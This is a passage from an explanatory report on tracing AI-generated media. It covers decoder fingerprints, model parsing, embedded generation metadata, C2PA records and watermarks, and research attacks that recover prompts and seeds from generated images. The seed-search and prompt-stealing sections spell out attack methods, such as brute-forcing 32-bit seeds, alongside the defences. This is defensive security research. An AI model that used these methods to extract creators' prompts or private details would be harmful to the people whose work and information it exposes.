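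Models that share a decoder are much harder to tell apart. EnCodec's peaks could come from MusicGen, MAGNeT or any other system that uses the same version of it. In generated speech, a peak may identify only the stage that turns the prediction into a waveform, not the model that determined the words and the voice. Liu and Liu cite Pizarro and colleagues (2024) for another approach to attribution, which subtracts a filtered copy of a recording from the original and uses the remainder as the fingerprint. This fingerprint can include learned details as well as peaks, and those details may differ between two models with the same design but different training.

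The rule can be extended to video by treating time as another direction in which a decoder upsamples. A layer with a stride of 2 that turns 15 frames per second into 30 could leave a faint flicker that repeats every two frames. Regular patterns could also appear across the height and width of the picture. Tests on songs do not show that these patterns would survive video compression, which discards small differences between frames.

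Video generators share components too. *JavisDiT++* and *JoVA*, for example, both use the Wan2.1 video decoder. The soundtrack could help narrow down which generator made a clip. A clip with traces of both the Wan2.1 decoder and AudioLDM2's audio decoder would fit *JavisDiT++* better than a system that uses only one of them. However, someone could have added the soundtrack later.

### Reading the settings from a recording

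The spacing of the peaks gives the decoder's total upsampling factor. If a file has 32,000 samples per second and peaks 50 hertz apart, the factor is 640. The spacing alone does not show how the designer divided this factor among the layers. For example, strides of 8, 5, 4 and 4 allow peaks at the same positions as strides of 4, 4, 5 and 8.

The heights of the peaks may contain more information. In MusicGen's decoder, three of the four layers contribute to a peak at 2,000 hertz, but only the first contributes to one at 2,050 hertz. If the peaks at multiples of 400, 2,000 and 8,000 hertz stand out, the ratios between those frequencies suggest the individual strides. Afchar and colleagues propose that the peaks could reveal every layer's stride if they survive well enough. But the heights also depend on the learned filters, so a layer could be hard to detect if training weakened its peaks.

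Liu, Meerza and colleagues make the spacing clearer by applying a second Fourier transform to the spectrum, which turns evenly spaced peaks into a few sharp spikes. In their example, a generated clip had these spikes and a human performance did not. Bordovský's result is a reason for caution, because a sustained note on a real instrument also has evenly spaced peaks. Averaging over a long track first should reduce this problem.

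All these calculations started from decoders whose design was public. Nobody in these studies inferred a closed system's strides and had the company confirm them, whereas OpenAI confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured in its text models. The evidence on Suno and Udio indicates that their output is recognisably synthetic, but it doesn't establish any particular setting.

### Predicting settings from a picture

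In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (2021), Asnani, Yin and colleagues trained networks to infer a model's settings from a single image it generated, a task they call model parsing. They collected 1,000 images from each of 116 models and recorded each model's design from its published description.

The first network, the fingerprint network, turns a picture into an estimate of the noise pattern that the generator left in it. The researchers had no correct patterns to train on, so they specified what a fingerprint should look like. Training minimised a weighted sum of four terms:

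λ₁ · overall strength + λ₂ · low-frequency content − λ₃ · strongest high-frequency component + λ₄ · difference between the spectrum and its mirror image

The first two terms keep the pattern faint and remove the picture's large shapes. The third favours fine, repeating detail, which upsampling tends to produce. The fourth swaps the horizontal and vertical directions of the spectrum, based on an earlier finding that generated images often have similar energy in both.

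The second network, the parsing network, uses this pattern to predict 15 features of the architecture. Nine are numbers, such as the count of layers or parameters, and six are categories, such as the type of upsampling. The network also predicts which of 10 loss functions (formulas that measure error in training) the developers used. To make this easier, Asnani and colleagues grouped similar models. One part of the network predicts the group's average settings, and another predicts how far the particular model differs from them. If the group's average is 40 layers and the predicted difference is −6, the network predicts 34 layers.

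The loss function affects a generator's learned weights, which can change the heights of the upsampling peaks and other details of the image. It does not affect the positions of the peaks, so model parsing uses information beyond those positions.

The researchers tested the system on models left out of its training and described the results as "encouraging", which is a much weaker claim than exact recovery of the settings. The networks may also have learned to recognise a family of models and predict its usual settings. Many models in a family share the same type of upsampling, so a correct prediction does not prove that the network detected the upsampling type from the picture. A stricter test would train two models that differ in only one setting and check whether only the prediction for that setting changes.

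The fingerprint network also handled easier tasks. With an added classifier, it matched or beat earlier methods at identifying which of several known models had made an image. This test assumes that the true source is among the candidates, so it can give a confident wrong answer for an image from a new model. Asnani and colleagues also used the network to judge whether two images came from the same model, which could help connect the pictures in a disinformation campaign even if the model was unknown.

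None of this shows that model parsing works on current image generators. The collection had 81 generative adversarial networks, which are an older design, and no diffusion models. Its largest model had 267 million parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion also uses a separate decoder to produce the pixels, and the finest regular patterns in a picture are likely to come from that decoder. Those patterns could reveal how the decoder upsamples, but they would reveal little about the number of layers in the much larger network before it.

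## Prompts, seeds and metadata carried by the finished file

Pictures from the same model share marks left by its decoder, but a file can also reveal how a user made that particular picture. Many programs write the prompt and seed into the file's metadata as plain text, which anyone can read. Researchers have also recovered prompts and seeds from pictures alone.

### What the software writes into the file

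ComfyUI is a program in which users build a generation process by connecting blocks on a canvas. By default, it saves that process inside the finished file. ComfyUI's *Workflow Metadata* describes two fields. The "workflow" field contains the whole diagram, including the layout of the blocks. The "prompt" field contains everything the server needs to run the process, which normally includes the user's words, the seed and the name of the model file.

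ComfyUI writes these fields into PNG pictures, animated WebP files, and MP4 and WebM videos. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Embedded Workflow Editor* describes a tool that reads the workflow from FLAC and MP3 files, so sound files can carry this data too. Anyone who receives such a file can drag it onto ComfyUI's canvas to rebuild the workflow. The file doesn't include the models or input pictures, so the workflow may not run, but the recipient can still read the prompt and settings.

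AUTOMATIC1111, a popular web interface for Stable Diffusion, also saves the generation settings in its PNG and JPEG files. Both programs let users switch this off, but the metadata doesn't change the visible picture, so a user who doesn't know about it has no reason to.

A prompt in a file's metadata is weak evidence of how someone made the picture, because anyone can replace the prompt with a metadata editor. ComfyUI warns that the metadata is not a digital signature and that other software should treat it as untrusted. If someone with the same model ran the saved workflow and the result closely matched the picture, the metadata would very probably be genuine.

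### Signed records and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its records so that software can detect tampering. The program that makes or edits a file attaches a manifest, which is a set of statements about the file's origin, and signs it cryptographically. For a new AI-generated file, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) lists three minimum details: the time of creation, the tool, and a code showing that the file came from generative AI. Developers can add a separate disclosure about the model. Google's version of the disclosure format requires the model's type but not its name.

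The minimum C2PA record reveals neither the prompt nor the seed. However, the standard also lets developers record prompts, reference images and generation settings, which C2PA calls an "AI generation recipe". A valid record can therefore reveal anything from the tool alone to the user's whole method.

An invisible watermark such as SynthID is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when software deletes the metadata. SynthID does not contain the user's prompt, but C2PA's guidance for developers describes watermarks that contain an identifier, which software can use to look up the file's full manifest in an online repository. If that manifest is public and includes the prompt, deleting the file's metadata does not keep the prompt private.

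A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the signer made it, but the statements in it may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with files whose valid C2PA records claimed human authorship, although their pixels contained a watermark for AI-generated content. The files passed both checks because neither check uses the other's result.

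### What platforms remove

In October 2025, the Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it to eight social platforms. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

Removing metadata this way protects users who unknowingly left a prompt in the file, but it also destroys evidence of the file's origin. The test covered only C2PA records, though platforms that re-encode uploads probably remove ComfyUI's fields too. A user who emails the original file still sends the metadata with it. Some sites publish these details on purpose, such as CivitAI, where people share AI-generated images and many pictures are shown with their prompt and seed.

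Labelling had improved by March 2026, when the online publication Indicator repeated one of its earlier studies. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, explains that Meta marks its images in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA. A platform can read a record, add a label and then delete the record from the file that people download, so these results don't show that platforms now keep the records.

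A missing record is also poor evidence that a file was made without AI. The Washington Post notes that Sora's version for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a C2PA record. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that even C2PA's own software found no C2PA record in Sora 2 videos with the visible watermark, despite OpenAI's claim that all Sora videos had such a record. The Post did find a record in its clip, so the result may have depended on how the user downloaded the videos.

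### Rewritten prompts that the service returns

Some services return the rewritten prompt to the developer with the picture. DALL-E 3 did this in a field called "revised_prompt". In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the rewriter expanded the six-word request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to 86 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft could not switch the rewriter off.

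This disclosure is intentional, and the rewritten prompts helped Baum and Villasenor study DALL-E 3. The field did not contain the rewriter's instructions, which Microsoft describes only as a system message for safety and quality. An observer could infer some of them by comparing many requests with their rewritten versions.

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on March 4, 2026. Whether OpenAI now returns a rewritten prompt depends on which API the developer uses. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends the Image API for single pictures and the Responses API for conversations. In the Responses API, a language model such as GPT-5.5 revises the prompt, and OpenAI returns the new version in the same field as before. In the Image API, OpenAI returns that field only for DALL-E 3. Developers who send a request directly to a newer image model therefore receive no rewritten text, and they can't tell from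 the missing field whether the prompt was rewritten.

### Recovering a prompt from the picture

Even without metadata, a picture contains clues to its prompt. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this because people sell prompts. On the marketplace PromptBase, buyers see sample pictures before paying for a prompt, so someone who could work out the prompt from the sample would not need to buy it. The paper estimates that the top 50 sellers there sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, or roughly $4 each.

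PromptStealer is a system that reconstructs a prompt from a generated picture. One network describes the subject, such as "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest", and another chooses modifiers, such as "diffuse lighting" or an artist's name, from a list of 7,672. The system then joins the results. Its developers collected 61,467 prompts and their pictures from Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion images. They divided each prompt into a subject and modifiers, and found an average of 11 modifiers per prompt.

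They compared PromptStealer with an ordinary captioning model, the same model after further training on the Lexica data, and CLIP Interrogator, an existing tool that looks for words to fit a picture. The first three scores below run up to 1. For the last, people rated the original picture and pictures made with the recovered prompt from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar):

| Method | Meaning of the prompt | Modifiers | Picture | Human rating |
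|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Captioning model, further trained | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

The modifier score is

modifiers in both prompts ÷ different modifiers in either prompt

If both prompts have 11 modifiers, a score of 0.43 means they share between six and seven. The score counts "digital art" and "digital painting" as different, so it understates how close some guesses were.

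Part of this success may come from Stable Diffusion users' prompt-writing habits rather than from information in the picture. The word "artstation" appears 46,357 times in the 61,467 prompts, so a program that always guessed it would often be right without using the picture. None of the three comparison methods is such a program. Artist names are better evidence that the picture reveals the prompt, because even the most common one, Greg Rutkowski, appears only 11,552 times. PromptStealer scored 0.49 on artist names, which would be hard to achieve by always guessing the most popular artists.

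The human ratings cover only ten original pictures. In a separate test on ten prompts from marketplaces, PromptStealer's modifier score fell to 0.22, and its picture score of 0.83 was no better than the fine-tuned captioning model's. People still rated PromptStealer's results higher, at 4.05 to 3.35. A prompt that produces similar pictures may be good enough for a buyer who wants a certain style, even if most of its words are wrong.

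Prompt buyers often want to reuse a style with a new subject. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes attacks that recover the prompt of one picture from those that recover a reusable template from several pictures in the same style. PromptStealer also did better with several pictures. Its score for meaning rose from 0.70 to 0.77 when Shen and colleagues combined its guesses for pictures made from the same prompt.

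*Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later system, Prometheus, which creates new modifiers for each picture and improves its guess with feedback from a substitute model. On real-world prompts, it scored 0.912 for picture similarity and 0.814 for prompt similarity, up to 0.142 and 0.200 better than earlier methods. These scores cannot be compared directly with PromptStealer's because the tests used different prompts.

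A prompt rewriter limits what any of these methods can recover. The image model in Microsoft's Seattle example received the rewriter's 86-word version, so a perfect recovery would reproduce that text and might not show which six words the user typed.

### Why a known seed makes recovery easier

Some recovery methods try many possible prompts, generate a picture from each, and keep the prompts whose pictures are closest to the original. This works poorly without the seed, because the picture also depends on the seed.

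*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts to measure how much a picture changes when the prompt or the seed changes. Changing one modifier but keeping the seed gave a median difference of about 0.25 between the compressed versions of the two pictures, while changing only the seed gave a difference of about 1. Even the correct prompt can therefore look like a bad guess if the seed is wrong. Once the seed is right, most of the remaining difference comes from the words, so a search for the prompt can use that difference to measure its progress.

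The seed can be recovered because the starting noise leaves a trace in the finished picture and some programs choose from too few seeds. Several popular tools use a random number generator that uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. The standard code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose from only 100,000 seeds. Mächtle and colleagues searched the full 32-bit range for 50 pictures from CivitAI and found the correct seed every time, taking about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors.

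According to the paper's abstract, this search would work for about 95% of the CivitAI images studied. That figure comes from an easier test on 895 images, in which the program had to distinguish the true seed from 100,000 random ones. The full search covered only the 50 images, which the researchers chose because they knew the software had used the weak generator. They suspect that later editing or a different random number generator explains most of the failures in the larger test. The attack also requires the exact model and its settings.

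PromptPirate, a prompt recovery system, uses the seed to search for modifiers. When given the subject, it scored 0.52 for visual similarity, compared with 0.47 for PromptStealer. PromptStealer was better at recovering the meaning of the original prompt, scoring 0.77 against 0.71. The comparison is imperfect because each system worked on pictures from the version of Stable Diffusion it was designed for.

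PromptPirate's final result seems to depend on the correct seed less than Mächtle and colleagues claim. They conclude that the correct seed is essential, but when they gave PromptPirate a wrong one for 50 prompts, its scores fell by only 5% on average. Their measurements with 1,000 prompts do show why the correct seed should help.

### Protecting prompts and seeds

Developers can prevent the seed search with a secure random number generator and 256-bit seeds. Mächtle and colleagues calculate that creating the noise would take about eight times as long, but total generation time would rise by less than 0.3%. Hugging Face acknowledged their report on its Diffusers software and planned no immediate change. A new random number generator would not protect pictures that users have already published.

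Hiding the prompt is harder because the features that reveal it are often the ones the user wanted. Shen and colleagues tested PromptShield, which adds faint noise to a picture to stop PromptStealer from identifying the artists named in the prompt. PromptStealer's score for artist names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and the human rating fell from 4.45 to 1.85. But the defender needed full access to the attacker's network, and the protection weakened when the attacker trained on protected pictures. Prometheus resisted several defences, including random noise and text watermarks.

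### Proof of origin and privacy

Whether metadata is a leak depends on what the user intended. An artist who shares a ComfyUI file to teach a technique discloses the workflow on purpose. But if the same artist sells prompts and posts the file as a sample, anyone who downloads it can read the prompt in the workflow without paying. A prompt can also contain details that may not be apparent from the picture, such as a client's name or a description of a private person.

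Provenance records create a similar conflict. A record needs only the tool and the source type to show that a picture is AI-generated. But a creator who wants to prove their contribution may need to show the prompts, reference images and edits, which a competitor would also need to copy the method. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats the records as a new source of data that others can store and use.

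C2PA's guidance offers some ways to limit this. A creator can keep a detailed record private and publish a version with parts removed, although the published version shows that something was removed. Developers can also encrypt part of a record, so a creator could keep the prompt secret and reveal it later if someone disputed the picture's origin. The guidance recommends that repositories let creators remove material and choose which records the public can search, but the companies that run the repositories do not have to follow it.

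Plain text has no comparable container for metadata. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email, the recipient gets only the characters, with no hidden field for the prompt or seed. C2PA lists text among the formats that cannot hold an embedded manifest, so a record of its origin must be stored elsewhere. This protects the prompt but makes the origin harder to prove. The protection ends if the user saves the answer as a PDF, which can carry a manifest.
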